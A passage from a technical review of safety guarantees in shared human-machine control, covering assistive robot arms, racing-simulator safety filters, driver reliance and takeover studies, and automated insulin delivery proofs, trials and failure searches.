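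Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, object to this all-or-nothing intervention. Their assistant estimates a probability for each goal and uses these estimates to decide how much help to blend in. They report success rates 6.3% higher than the best earlier methods they tested, which included interventional assistance. But their theorem compares the assistant with one that commits to the most likely goal, so it does not guarantee that the person will do at least as well as they would without help.

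### An assistant that returns control

An assistant can also stop helping when it doesn't recognise what the person is doing. *SARI*, by Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, applies this to robot arms for people with disabilities, who repeat the same tasks every day. One network learns from earlier sessions how the user does a task, such as opening the fridge, and a second estimates how familiar the user's present behaviour looks. The more familiar it looks, the more weight the arm's own action gets when it is blended with the user's input. When the user starts something new, the weight falls and the user regains control.

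If the arm mistakes a new goal for an old one, it pulls the user towards the old one. Jonnavittula and colleagues prove that the arm then settles no farther from the new goal than the maximum weight times the distance between the two goals. With a maximum weight of 0.6 and two cups 10 centimetres apart, it could stop 6 centimetres from the right cup. In the same model, the person alone would on average reach the cup exactly, so this limit also bounds how much worse the assistance can make the result.

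When the arm is less confident, the bound depends on how easily it can distinguish the goals. For one choice of noise in the user's movements, the bound peaks at about 12 centimetres when the goals are 1.4 metres apart and shrinks to about a millimetre at 5 metres. New goals are therefore hardest to handle when they are close, but not identical, to familiar ones.

The proof assumes that the arm has learned the user's past behaviour perfectly, and that the user pushes towards the goal with a strength that depends only on the remaining distance, plus random noise. A real user who felt the arm pulling the wrong way would probably push harder.

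Ten people used SARI with a robot arm to pick up and drop a lemon, pour soup and stir a pan. On new tasks, SARI's confidence was much lower than a competing system's, which kept assisting with the wrong task and slowed people down. Nine of the ten preferred SARI. In another study with ten people, SARI made familiar tasks take less effort. One disabled person who uses robot arms daily also tried it in a pilot study.

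### Actions the person can no longer reach

In the study of familiar tasks, Jonnavittula and colleagues also showed how an older kind of assistant can fail. It predicted the user's goal from a fixed list containing only a notepad and a tape measure. When a user tried to open a drawer next to the notepad, the assistant predicted with high confidence that the notepad was the goal and kept pulling the arm towards it. The user kept pulling towards the drawer, and the arm got stuck.

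According to *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024), assistance based on predicted goals relies on strong assumptions about the user's behaviour that may not hold in practice. If the assistant has the wrong goal and its commands get enough weight when blended with the user's, the user cannot produce some actions. Suppose each can command a speed from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and the assistant's command has a weight of 0.6 and the user's 0.4. If the assistant pushes right at full speed while the user holds the joystick hard left, the arm's speed is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, so it still moves right and the user cannot stop or reverse it. The user could have done both alone, so this assistant violates a relative guarantee even if it helps most people most of the time.

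Jonnavittula and colleagues capped the weight at 0.6 in the cooking study so that people could always steer. By this arithmetic, the cap alone would not always let people stop the arm, and they also depend on the weight falling as their behaviour becomes less familiar.

Another danger, which Jonnavittula and colleagues point out, is that an assistant can reinforce its own prediction. It moves the arm towards a cup, counts the movement as evidence that the person wants the cup, and pushes harder. This resembles the drifting workload limits, since in both cases the software assesses the person from motion it partly caused. SARI reduces the problem by recording the user's joystick commands but not its own. It still uses the arm's position, which its assistance affects.

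The methods differ in how much they restrict the person. The pilot-anchored filter never removes the pilot's command, and it keeps the aircraft near the path the pilot would have flown alone. Interventional assistance can replace the person's action completely, so the person may be unable to reach a goal that is missing from the method's list of goals.

### When the unaided person changes

Nobody can observe the same drive with and without the assistant, so any relative guarantee is hard to check. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies this problem for software that narrows down a list of answers and makes people choose from the rest. It defines harm as failing with the system when the person would have succeeded alone, which can happen even if the system improves average accuracy. The paper gives a way to keep the frequency of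 harm below a chosen level, but only under an unverifiable assumption about how people choose. The bound for interventional assistance also concerns an average, so it could hold even if some players crashed on attempts where they would have landed alone.

Comparing against the unaided person is also difficult because people may change how they act once they have help. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), which introduced a widely used way of assisting towards several possible goals at once, assumes that users don't change their strategy in response to the help. Some of its test users did, giving the robot as little input as possible and letting it do the rest.

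Over a longer period, people may also lose skill. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant designed to teach drivers, using driving simulations with 60 people. It improved people's unassisted driving by up to seven times as much as ordinary blended assistance did. The assistant guides drivers towards situations where help makes the most difference, then gives less help there. This could keep the unaided driver competent, but the driver would get less assistance.

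Suppose a driver would crash once every 100,000 km alone and once every 200,000 km with an assistant. After years of relying on it, the same driver might crash once every 50,000 km alone and once every 80,000 km with it. The driver is still safer with the assistant than without it, but less safe than when driving alone before using it. Updating the model of the unaided driver every year would hide this decline, because the standard would fall along with the driver's skill.

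Keeping the old model gives a fair standard of comparison, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because the present driver has to take over if the assistant disengages. The proofs assume that this driver still behaves as the old model describes.

Disengaging can therefore be dangerous even though it is always mathematically permitted. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s round a bend with a radius of 500 metres, and the assistant doing most of the steering cuts out and the wheels straighten, the car will be about 2 metres off its path after 1.5 seconds. A driver who had been steering all along would hardly notice the assistant cutting out, but one who had been looking at the scenery might not react in time. Disengaging is less risky for a kitchen robot arm, which can usually just stop.

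Uzun and Yildiz's lower workload limit offers some protection here. It keeps the pilot about as busy as they would be alone, which makes a sudden disengagement less of a shock and may help preserve skill. These benefits are a reason to accept the loss of some useful assistance. However, their workload measure counts only the pilot's commands, and a person can move a stick without paying much attention.

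### Errors that remain

These methods mainly reduce slips and clumsy movements. Interventional assistance catches actions that are bad whatever the person wants, such as firing the wrong thruster just before touchdown. SARI can steady a shaky hand on a familiar task. The pilot-anchored filter limits the errors that a bad assistant adds and still lets a good one reduce the tracking error somewhat, but it does not itself correct the pilot.

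These guarantees don't rule out deliberate risks, because the unaided person would take them too. If a pilot decides to dive dangerously low, the simulated pilot receives the same target and also dives, so the filter detects no deviation. SARI imitates what its user has done before, so if someone habitually carries a full cup over a laptop, the robot arm may come to do so automatically. Interventional assistance allows a risky approach if it suits even one of the goals on its list. If the person's goal isn't on the list, the copilot may override a deliberate action as though it were a mistake, which could prevent a crash or block the only manoeuvre that would have avoided one.

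## Experiments with people in simulators and laboratories

Researchers can estimate an assistant's average effect by giving it to one group of drivers and comparing them with a similar group who drive without it. The estimate doesn't require a mathematical model of the driver, but it applies only to the people, task and time period studied.

### Eighty-three drivers at Silverstone

Oh and colleagues tested their racing co-driver on 83 volunteers, who drove a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit. The other car on the track was a less powerful Mazda, which encouraged them to overtake. Of the volunteers, 29 drove with the smooth filter, which corrects the driver early and gently. Another 29 had a last-moment override, which does nothing until the safety margin has run out and then replaces the driver's command. The remaining 25 had no help. Both filters used the same trained network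 to estimate the margin, so they differed only in how they intervened.

Everyone drove for five minutes alone, then ten minutes with whatever their group received, then another five minutes alone. Before the middle session, the researchers told all the drivers that they might get AI assistance, including the 25 who got none. This guards against a placebo effect, since people may drive differently if they believe a computer is protecting them. The unassisted group shows how much drivers improve through practice alone.

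Drivers with the smooth filter had nearly zero failures, significantly fewer than the unassisted group. They also left the track significantly less often. They had fewer collisions, but that difference could be due to chance.

One likely reason is that the researchers had not trained the filter against opponents who try to cause a crash. Another is that people driving without help often overtook where real racing drivers wouldn't, then slid off the track because they were going too fast. The simulator recorded this as leaving the track, so the collision count may understate how dangerously they drove near the other car. The study is good evidence that the filter keeps novices on the track, but weaker evidence that it keeps them away from other cars. It also doesn't distinguish failed deliberate risks from mistakes such as braking too late, so it doesn't separately measure how much the filter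 reduces unintended errors.

The two filters did not differ significantly in failures, but drivers with the smooth filter felt significantly more in control than those with the override, and about as much in control as those with no filter. The smooth filter changed the driver's commands more often (30.3% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the override), but its changes were smaller, averaging 0.184 against 0.305 on a scale where going from no braking to full braking counts as 2. People seem to mind a few large corrections more than many small ones. This could affect safety outside the laboratory, because some drivers switch off lane-keeping systems that work well but feel unpleasant.

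Some of the other ratings are harder to interpret. The unassisted group also rated an assistant's trustworthiness and competence, although it had no assistant. The two questions about predictability were supposed to measure the same thing, but the answers to them had a consistency score of only 0.175. Researchers usually want at least 0.7.

The filter that people drove with also differed from the one in the proof, which considers every command the car can carry out and picks the acceptable one closest to the driver's. When Oh and colleagues searched that whole range using the trained network, the safety results were unsatisfactory. They therefore considered only commands on the line between the driver's command and that of a separately trained fallback. This made up for some of the network's errors, and the near-zero failure rate was measured with this modified filter. *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't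 Drive You Off the Track*, d'Oleire Uquillas's summary on a Princeton blog, describes the filter as "letting you skim the edge, but never cross it". The theorem supports that "never", but the experiment showed only that failures were rare.

### Two safe commands that collide

The racing filter corrects one person's command, whereas the software for a remote-controlled robot arm often blends the operator's command with the automation's. As with the car and the obstacle, an even blend of two safe commands can cause a collision, and so can a very uneven one.

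Suppose an operator aims to pass the gripper 12 centimetres to the left of a vertical bar, the automation aims 12 centimetres to the right, and the gripper must stay at least 10 centimetres from the bar. Even if the automation's weight is only 10%, the blended target is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 12 = 9.6 centimetres to the left, which is too close. Checking each command separately can't detect this problem, because both commands are safe on their own. The blend can be unsafe because the set of safe positions is *non-convex*, meaning that a straight line between two points in the set can pass outside it.

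Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, therefore put the filter after the blending. A robot arm's software already has to convert the desired hand position into joint angles, a calculation called *inverse kinematics*. BarrierIK adds a barrier condition to this calculation, based on the distance between each obstacle and the nearest part of the arm. The condition also covers the elbow, which can hit a shelf even when the hand is clear of it.

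The experiments compared BarrierIK with a controller that ignored obstacles and one that penalized closeness to them. The second controller can let the arm collide with an obstacle if that brings the hand closer to its target. In the first tests, the arm followed fixed paths with no person involved. One path was designed to clip the edges of a shelf. On average, the arm made 44.1 contacts per run when it ignored obstacles, 19.3 with the penalty and 16.8 with BarrierIK. Among slowly moving obstacles, the averages were 13.4, 1.6 and 2.1, so BarrierIK did not reduce contacts compared with the penalty.

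Guler and colleagues measured *violation time*, the share of time steps in which any part of the arm overlapped an obstacle, and *minimum clearance*, the smallest distance between the arm and an obstacle, which is negative when they overlap. BarrierIK did markedly better than the cost-based controller on both measures, so its contacts were shorter and shallower. But its minimum clearance was still negative, which means the arm still hit obstacles. The software moves the arm in small steps and uses a linear approximation of the barrier condition at each step, and these approximations let the arm cross the limit.

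Ten people then used the arm in virtual reality to put three coloured cubes in a basket surrounded by clutter. Each person tried each of the three controllers five times with blending and five times without. An attempt failed if it took more than three minutes or involved more than five collisions. Most combinations succeeded about 80% of the time.

Blending led to more collisions under the two controllers that lacked a barrier. Adding BarrierIK reduced them, but people had the fewest collisions when they used BarrierIK without blending. In this task, the automation's guidance seems to have added risk, and the filter removed only part of it. Because there were so few participants, Guler and colleagues treat the collision results as trends.

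One group of participants preferred blended control with BarrierIK, and another preferred the plain controller, which had no guidance or obstacle protection. Neither was the combination with the fewest collisions, so a designer can't judge safety by users' satisfaction.

*A Shared Autonomy Framework for Assisted Teleoperation Using Control Barrier Functions* (Sun, 2025) compares BarrierIK with a newer controller that handles the operator's command, the guidance and the barrier conditions in a single calculation. The newer controller kept the arm clear of obstacles, while BarrierIK failed noticeably more often in cluttered scenes. Sun, who also worked on BarrierIK, attributes the difference to its weaker safety guarantees. However, each failure rate in the user study comes from only 12 attempts per scene, so a controller that never failed could still have a true failure rate of about 22%.

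### What people can do when the help stops

In the third session of the racing study, everyone drove alone again, which let Oh and colleagues check for over-reliance. The group that never had help got faster with each session. Both groups with filters were at their fastest in the middle session, then slowed when the filter was gone and ended up slightly slower than the unassisted group.

None of these differences was statistically significant, and lap times are an indirect measure of safety. The simulator made drivers restart from a standstill after each failure, so a slow lap can mean either a crash or careful driving. The pattern is consistent with over-reliance but is weak evidence of it.

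In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 48 people steer a simulated race car while software controlled the speed. After eight runs alone, each person did 25 training runs, took a ten-minute break, and did another eight runs alone. During training, one group had no help, another had full steering help, and a third had help that faded as their driving improved. The researchers scored the driving from 0 to 100, based on how much of the lap people completed, how fast they were, and how far they strayed off the track.

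| Help during training | Score before | Score at the end of training | Score afterwards, alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.5 | about 70 | 68.0 |
| Full | 39.2 | about 95 | 63.4 |
| Fading | 49.6 | about 85 | 86.8 |

People with full help drove best during training, but alone they drove no better than people who had taught themselves. Their assisted driving was therefore a poor measure of how well they could drive without help.

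The full-help group also strayed the most. On completed laps, the area between their path and the edge of the track averaged 111 square metres, compared with 64 for the self-taught group and 19 for the fading group, though the difference between the full-help and self-taught groups could be due to chance. After training, the wheel no longer guided the full-help group and instead pulled back towards the centre as a real one does, which they had not felt since before training. Shen and colleagues suggest that this sudden change confused them, so they hesitated and turned too late.

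With full help in this experiment, a motor cancelled the force of the driver's hands, so people were mostly holding a wheel that steered itself. Ordinary steering assistance leaves the driver with more to do and would probably interfere less with learning. The fading group also did their last two training runs without help, which gave them recent practice at the task in the final test. This can't fully explain their lead, because the self-taught group had practised without help throughout.

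In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019), 20 people flew a simulated lunar lander with an assistant that had no information about their destination. The assistant blocked commands that conflicted with keeping the lander stable and clear of obstacles, and took over when the lander got too close to an obstacle. People completed 96.0% of flights safely with the assistant and 38.5% without it. Assisted flights were slower, though. On the easiest course, successful flights took an average of 27 seconds with the assistant and 15.5 seconds without it.

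People who had flown with the assistant first also did better alone, succeeding on 46% of unassisted flights, compared with 34% for those who flew alone first. The difference was clearest on the hardest course, a narrow passage, where they succeeded on 18% of flights and the other group on none.

This result doesn't really contradict Shen and colleagues, because the comparisons are different. The people who started with the assistant had already practised each course when they flew it alone, and the others had not, so the result shows that assisted practice can be better than no practice. In the racing experiment, everyone had the same number of training runs, and full help was no better than practising alone. The type of help probably matters too, since the lander's assistant left people to find their own way, whereas the racing wheel steered for them. The results from the fading group and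 from Srivastava and colleagues, whose assistant also held back some help, suggest that people learn best when they still have something to do.

### Ordinary driving and dangerous moments

Shen and colleagues list earlier experiments in which guidance through the steering wheel reduced the driver's workload or improved their driving. These gains are weak evidence about crashes because they are averages over driving in which nothing goes wrong. An assistant that helps in ordinary driving can still do harm in the few short moments on which safety heavily depends, such as when the guidance is wrong, when it suddenly stops, or when the driver and the automation pull the wheel in opposite directions.

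Suppose drivers have 10 crashes per million kilometres without help, and an assistant reduces this to 5 while it works, but it stops working once every 10,000 kilometres, or 100 times per million. If drivers crash in 1% of these failures, there are 6 crashes per million kilometres and the assistant is worth having. If they crash in 6% of the failures, there are 11, and the drivers would be safer without it. A simulator study of ordinary driving would find that the assistant halves crashes at either failure crash rate.

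Researchers have to make the assistant fail or hand back control to see what people do. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) focuses on the first seconds after drivers take over from the automation, when the risk is higher and their state of mind is changing quickly. An average over a whole drive would hide what happens in those seconds. The study used a full-size simulator that recorded steering, throttle and braking 60 times a second.

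The rule for handing over control matters as well. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares manual steering with two kinds of automation, one that guides the driver through the steering wheel and one that takes turns with the driver. The turn-taking version gives up control entirely when the driver applies more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel, and takes it back after the torque has stayed below that level for more than a second. At the rim of an ordinary steering wheel, this threshold corresponds to a force roughly equal to the weight of a small apple. A driver can therefore overrule the automation very easily, but might also do so by accident, by resting a hand on the wheel.

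After each trial, the participants rated whether they had enough control over the car. These ratings are useful, but they don't measure whether a driver can recover when something goes wrong, since a driver may feel entirely in control until the guidance stops.

One suggestion for avoiding these after-effects is to help only when the driver strays outside acceptable limits, so that the driver does the routine steering and stays in practice. Safety filters are supposed to work like this, but a filter that acts early can end up helping much of the time. The smooth racing filter was active for nearly a third of the session. People liked it for its small corrections, which drivers may also easily mistake for their own good driving.

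### How people choose to rely on automation

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who got help and when, although owners of real cars can usually decide for themselves. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) let drivers in a simulator switch adaptive cruise control on and off as they liked. The drivers sometimes had to do mental arithmetic as well. They used the cruise control less in complex driving environments than in simple ones.

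Switching the system off in heavy traffic may be sensible, since drivers may know that it copes badly with complicated traffic. But it makes the system's benefit harder to estimate. If most of the errors an assistant can prevent occur in heavy traffic, and people switch it off there, an experiment that makes everyone use it will overstate how much it helps. Comparing people who have it on with people who have it off would also mislead, because they would be driving in different conditions.

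*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) studied how reliance develops in 16 people aged 19 to 31, who each spent about an hour with automation that never made a mistake. This is a reasonable way to study how trust builds, but it can't show whether people who have come to trust the automation would notice its first mistake, or how much they would rely on the automation afterwards.

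### Short sessions and harmless crashes

Experiments like these measure large, frequent effects well. If beginners leave the track every few minutes, ten minutes of driving each is enough to show whether a filter prevents it, and the racing study leaves little doubt that its filter does. They are also useful for comparing designs. Oh and colleagues needed people in the simulator to find that drivers feel more in control with a filter that intervenes more often.

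These experiments are too short to measure how often rare failures occur. The 29 drivers with the smooth filter used it for a total of 290 minutes. Even zero failures in that time would be consistent with a true rate of one failure every hour and a half. That rate would be far too high for a car on a public road, although it would be excellent for novices in a racing car.

The low stakes can also distort the results. A driver who crashes in the racing simulator loses only a few seconds, which may be why people tried to overtake in such unlikely places. In a real car they would probably take fewer risks, so the filter would have fewer failures to prevent. But they might also be more frightened, and react differently, when the car braked on its own. None of the racing drivers could feel the car move, so they lacked a cue that real drivers use to sense a skid.

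The volunteers are mostly young and often unusually interested in the task. The drivers in Shen and colleagues' study were 23 years old on average, and 37 of the 48 had driven a race car or a go-kart before. Older drivers react more slowly and may find it harder to adjust when guidance stops. Some people may also perform worse with the assistant even when the average improves, and groups of ten or twenty are too small to identify them reliably.

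The biggest limitation of these experiments is their short duration. Participants in the racing study used the filter for ten minutes, and Shen and colleagues gave their drivers a ten-minute break before testing what they had learned. Neither experiment could show whether drivers start braking later after a month, or forget after two years how the car handles without help. Participants in a longer experiment with the same equipment would have to return to the laboratory for months, and they would still know that the crashes weren't real.

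## Insulin delivery: proofs, trials and daily use

People with type 1 diabetes no longer produce insulin, the hormone that most cells need to take glucose from the blood, so they have to supply it themselves. Many now wear a system that automates part of this. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Too much insulin can drive glucose far below 70 and kill within hours, while too little can kill within days. Glucose that often stays above 180 damages the eyes, kidneys and heart over years.

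Most commercial systems are *hybrid*. The software adjusts the background supply of insulin, but wearers announce each meal, estimate its carbohydrates and take an extra dose for it. They can also take extra insulin at other times. In *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues write the total dose as u = u_c + b, where u_c comes from the software and b from the wearer. Unlike the assistant in Uzun and Yildiz's aircraft, the software can't cancel the person's command, because a pump can't deliver a negative dose.

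Kushner, Bequette and colleagues compare automated insulin delivery to driving a car that has an accelerator but no brakes, in *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*. The accelerator also sticks, because insulin takes over an hour to reach its full effect and keeps working for three to five hours. If glucose is falling too fast, the software can only stop the pump and wait for the liver to release more glucose. Eating sugar works much faster, but only the wearer can do that.

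### The Glycemic Safety Tube

In *Glycemic Safety Tube*, Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) prove that their controller keeps glucose in range without knowing when the person eats. This worst-case guarantee covers every patient whose physiology lies within stated bounds and every meal that adds glucose no faster than a stated maximum, provided that a list of conditions holds.

The proof uses a simple model of the body, in which glucose changes at the rate

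Ġ = −S_G G − X(G + G_b) + D

Here G_b is the person's resting glucose level, G is the current deviation from it, and D is the rate at which food adds glucose. S_G measures how strongly the body returns glucose to that level unaided, and X is the effect of insulin on the tissues. Two more equations describe how the pump raises the insulin level in the blood and how that level gradually raises X.

The controller works backwards through these equations. It first calculates how much insulin effect it wants, which is zero when glucose is in the lower half of the range and rises to a maximum at 180. From this it calculates the insulin level it wants in the blood, and from that the pump rate. The proof then examines each limit in turn and shows that glucose would be moving back into the range if it ever reached one. This requires several conditions:

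- At 180, the maximum insulin effect must remove glucose faster than the largest permitted meal adds it.
- At 70, the controller asks for no insulin, but some is still working. The body must raise glucose faster than this leftover insulin lowers it.
- The pump must be powerful enough to raise the insulin level as fast as the controller wants.
- Since the pump can't withdraw insulin, the body must clear it, and its effect must fade, as fast as the controller wants less of it.

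The conditions at 70 and on fading are hard to meet together. With a resting level of 80 and the average parameters that Singh and colleagues list, the body raises glucose by 0.28 mg/dL per minute at 70, while leftover insulin lowers it by 70X, so X must stay below 0.004. The effect fades by 2.5% a minute, so from that level it can fall by at most 0.0001 each minute. The controller therefore must not reduce its target effect faster than this, and the published conditions apply the same limit to increases.

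Suppose a meal adds 5 mg/dL per minute, roughly the peak for a large one. To meet the first condition, the controller's maximum X must exceed 5/180, or about 0.028. At 0.0001 a minute, X would need more than four and a half hours to reach that value. The meal would raise glucose from 125, the middle of the range, to 180 in about 20 minutes. With these numbers, the conditions can't all hold, so the theorem doesn't cover such a meal.

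Singh and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation. Glucose stayed in the range throughout three days of unannounced meals of up to 70 grams of carbohydrate. It also stayed there for a simulated patient three times as sensitive to insulin, and in 300 further runs with varied patients and meals. Singh and colleagues present these results as confirming the theorem. Given the calculation above, the results seem better read as evidence that the controller works in this model, including in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

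They also ran it in a more detailed simulator with 13 variables instead of three. Six virtual patients eating three meals a day spent an average of 93.4% of the time in range. Their glucose never fell below 70 but was above 180 the rest of the time, so the upper limit no longer held. The three-variable model leaves out both the time insulin takes to get from under the skin into the blood and the delay in the sensor. Singh and colleagues consider extending the proof to the larger model an open problem.

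### A dose that the software cannot take back

The theorem models the wearer's effect on glucose only through meals. It assumes that the controller delivers all the insulin and that nothing the wearer does can lower glucose. In reality, the wearer acts as a second controller because they can also deliver insulin through the same pump.

Suppose a wearer's glucose is 180 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers it by 50 mg/dL. The wearer takes 5 units by mistake, perhaps by announcing a 50-gram meal and then not eating it. That dose will lower glucose by 250 mg/dL. The software responds by withholding 2 units of background insulin it would have delivered over the next few hours, which offsets 100 mg/dL of that drop. The result is 180 − 250 + 100 = 30 mg/dL, which is dangerously low.

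Once a pump has delivered too much insulin, a controller that acts only through insulin cannot guarantee that glucose won't fall too low, even if it recognises the mistake immediately. The wearer can eat to raise their glucose, if they are awake and notice in time. Researchers have also built pumps that deliver both insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

The designer could instead limit the manual dose. In this example, any dose up to 4.2 units would leave glucose at 70 or above. But the same person might need 8 units for a large dinner, and the pump can't detect whether they are about to eat. A strict limit would protect people who make mistakes, but it would also prevent others from getting enough insulin for a large meal, and some of them would probably use an insulin pen instead.

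A correct insulin dose can also become too large after it is taken. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of someone who takes the right amount for a meal and then exercises hard. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin. If each unit lowers glucose by 75 mg/dL instead of 50, a 5-unit dose lowers it by 375 mg/dL instead of 250.

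Some wearers deliberately mislead the software. In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, a 46-year-old woman describes entering "fake carbs" that she hasn't eaten to make her system dose more aggressively when her usual settings aren't enough. This may well be sensible, since she has information about her body that the software lacks. But a proof that treats announced meals as real meals would not apply to her.

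### Searching for failures

When engineers can't prove that a controller is safe, they can search for cases where it fails, a method called *falsification*. About a decade ago, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used this method on an overnight controller that was already in clinical trials. The controller predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead, stopped the pump if the prediction was 80 or lower, and added insulin if it was 150 or higher.

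Researchers connected the actual control software to a simulated patient and wrote down ten properties it should have. A search program then varied the times and sizes of two meals, the timing and size of the manual dose, and the error in each sensor reading, and found violations of eight. In some runs, the controller resumed background insulin while glucose was still below 70. In others, the patient's glucose went low with the controller on but stayed above 80 with it off, given the same meals and manual dose, so a relative guarantee would have failed for this controller.

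Sensor error was the main cause of the eight violations. The search could choose any error up to 20 mg/dL for each reading, including patterns that real sensors may never produce, so the number of violations doesn't show how often the controller would fail in use. The search found no violations of two properties, but this doesn't prove that they always hold. One of them, that the controller never adds extra insulin when glucose is 80 mg/dL or lower, held in about 750 simulations, but the search came close to violating it.

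Engineers also use simulation to test software updates. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) compares two versions of a dosing algorithm by replaying 24-hour stretches of real data. The method keeps the real sensor noise, but it assumes that insulin's effect is proportional to the dose, so it can't predict how the body would react to a drastic dosing error. It also can't show whether wearers would behave differently with the new version.

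### A small core that checks the learned part

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to predict meals and propose insulin doses, but treats it as untrusted and possibly malicious. A small core program, the BioKernel, checks every dose before it reaches the pump.

The core calculates its own dose with a simple rule that reacts only to measured glucose and insulin already delivered. The learned model may deliver insulin before this rule would, but only up to three hours' worth of background insulin. Someone who needs 1 unit an hour could receive up to 3 units early. If the person doesn't eat the predicted meal, the pump can hold back insulin for three hours while glucose from the liver uses up the excess. This limits the error, but glucose may still fall too low in the meantime.

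In simulation, Venugopalan and colleagues multiplied the learned model's doses by ten. Without the limit, 21 virtual patients had blood glucose below 70 mg/dL the whole time, which would have killed real people. With the limit, they were in range 78.2% of the time. When the model worked normally, the limit reduced time in range only slightly, from 88.4% to 86.8%.

The mathematical proofs in GlucOS cover critical parts of the software. Writing them exposed nine bugs, all outside the main dosing algorithms, in places such as the user settings. If sensor errors stay within the manufacturer's bounds, the proofs establish that the code does what its designers intended, but not that glucose stays in range. For example, the core catches a faulty pump driver that sends a 3-unit command twice, but a wearer who asks for 3 units twice will receive 6.

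GlucOS also compares the wearer's glucose with its own predictions, much as Fisac and colleagues' drone compared its motion with its model. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than predicted, the pump stops. If this lasts more than two hours, the system hands control to the wearer. During 90 days with one user, the check was triggered 9% of the time but never for longer than 65 minutes. In the one week that the researchers reviewed with the user, exercise caused all the longer episodes.

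Six of the seven people who used GlucOS used only its alerts, which warn of low glucose 15 minutes ahead. Their time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6% over two months, without a comparison group. The seventh used it to deliver insulin. In the week reported with the learned model, that person spent 97.2% of the time in range, up from 96.3% with the simple rule. This shows that the design can work outside a simulator, but it provides little evidence of how often it would fail.

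Blocking insulin to prevent low glucose can be unsafe because it can cause high glucose. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested learned controllers in simulation with a filter that blocked insulin at fixed glucose thresholds. For one controller, the filter reduced low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8%. For another, it raised high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%, and time in range fell from 78.7% to 73.2%. A filter that used a learned model to forecast glucose did better, with time in range of up to 86.9%, but its protection depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

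### Meals that the pump doesn't know about

Wearers often get their meal announcements wrong. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* cites a study in which people overestimated the carbohydrates in 49% of meals under 30 grams and underestimated them in 64% of meals of 60 grams or more. Overestimates lead to too much insulin, and underestimates to too little. Some people also forget to announce meals.

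In *The CRUMB study*, Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues (2026) measured how well a commercial system controls glucose when users don't announce a meal. Twenty adolescents ate the same 30-gram breakfasts with and without announcing them, in random order. Their glucose was in range for 82.9% of the four hours after an announced breakfast and 66.8% after an unannounced one, a difference of about 39 minutes. It peaked at an average of 182 mg/dL after announced breakfasts and 226 after unannounced ones, but was back near its starting level after four hours in both cases.

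They also spent less time below 70 when they didn't announce the meal (0.4%, compared with 2.5% when they did). The manual dose evidently prevents high glucose but causes some lows. The meals were small breakfasts, and everyone was good at counting carbohydrates and started with glucose between 80 and 150. Forgetting to announce dinner would probably be worse.

A system could try to detect a meal that the user has not announced. In *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) converted recordings of glucose and insulin into images and trained a neural network for each person to recognise unannounced snacks. The data came from only five people, with 7 to 18 snacks each. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each snack supplied about 30 images, so the test images may have closely resembled the training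 images. If they did, the true accuracy would be lower.

This is far too low for a detector that triggers insulin. A missed snack leads to a few hours of high glucose, whereas a false alarm delivers insulin for food the wearer hasn't eaten. If the detector only prompted the wearer with "Did you just eat?", a false alarm would be an annoyance.

Another option is to simplify meal announcements. Users of the iLet, a commercial system, report only whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller. In a trial of the MiniMed 780G described in *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, adolescents who chose among three fixed meal sizes spent 73.5% of the time in range, compared with 80.3% for those who counted carbohydrates. *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery* reports almost no difference in a crossover trial with another system, CamAPS (69.9% and 70.7%). Rough announcements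 therefore seem good enough for many people, though how much time in range they lose may depend on the algorithm.

### What the trials show

The average benefit of automated delivery is well established. *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery* reports a pooled increase in time in range of 10.9 percentage points, about 2.6 hours a day, compared with other ways of taking insulin. In a trial with 219 iLet users, time in range rose from 51% to 65%. These results come from whole systems with real wearers, including their forgotten meals and bad estimates, so they cover much that the proofs leave out.

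Severe lows, in which people typically need someone else's help, are so uncommon that the trials provide little evidence about them. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of randomised trials in young people, found no trial in which automated delivery increased time with low glucose, but time below 70 consists mostly of mild episodes. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* pooled four trials and estimated the risk of severe lows at 1.7 times that of the comparison groups, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 4.60, so the data are consistent with either a substantial reduction or a fourfold increase. For children under seven, *Efficacy and safety of hybrid closed-loop systems in children* gives an interval for the odds from 0.22 to 10.51.

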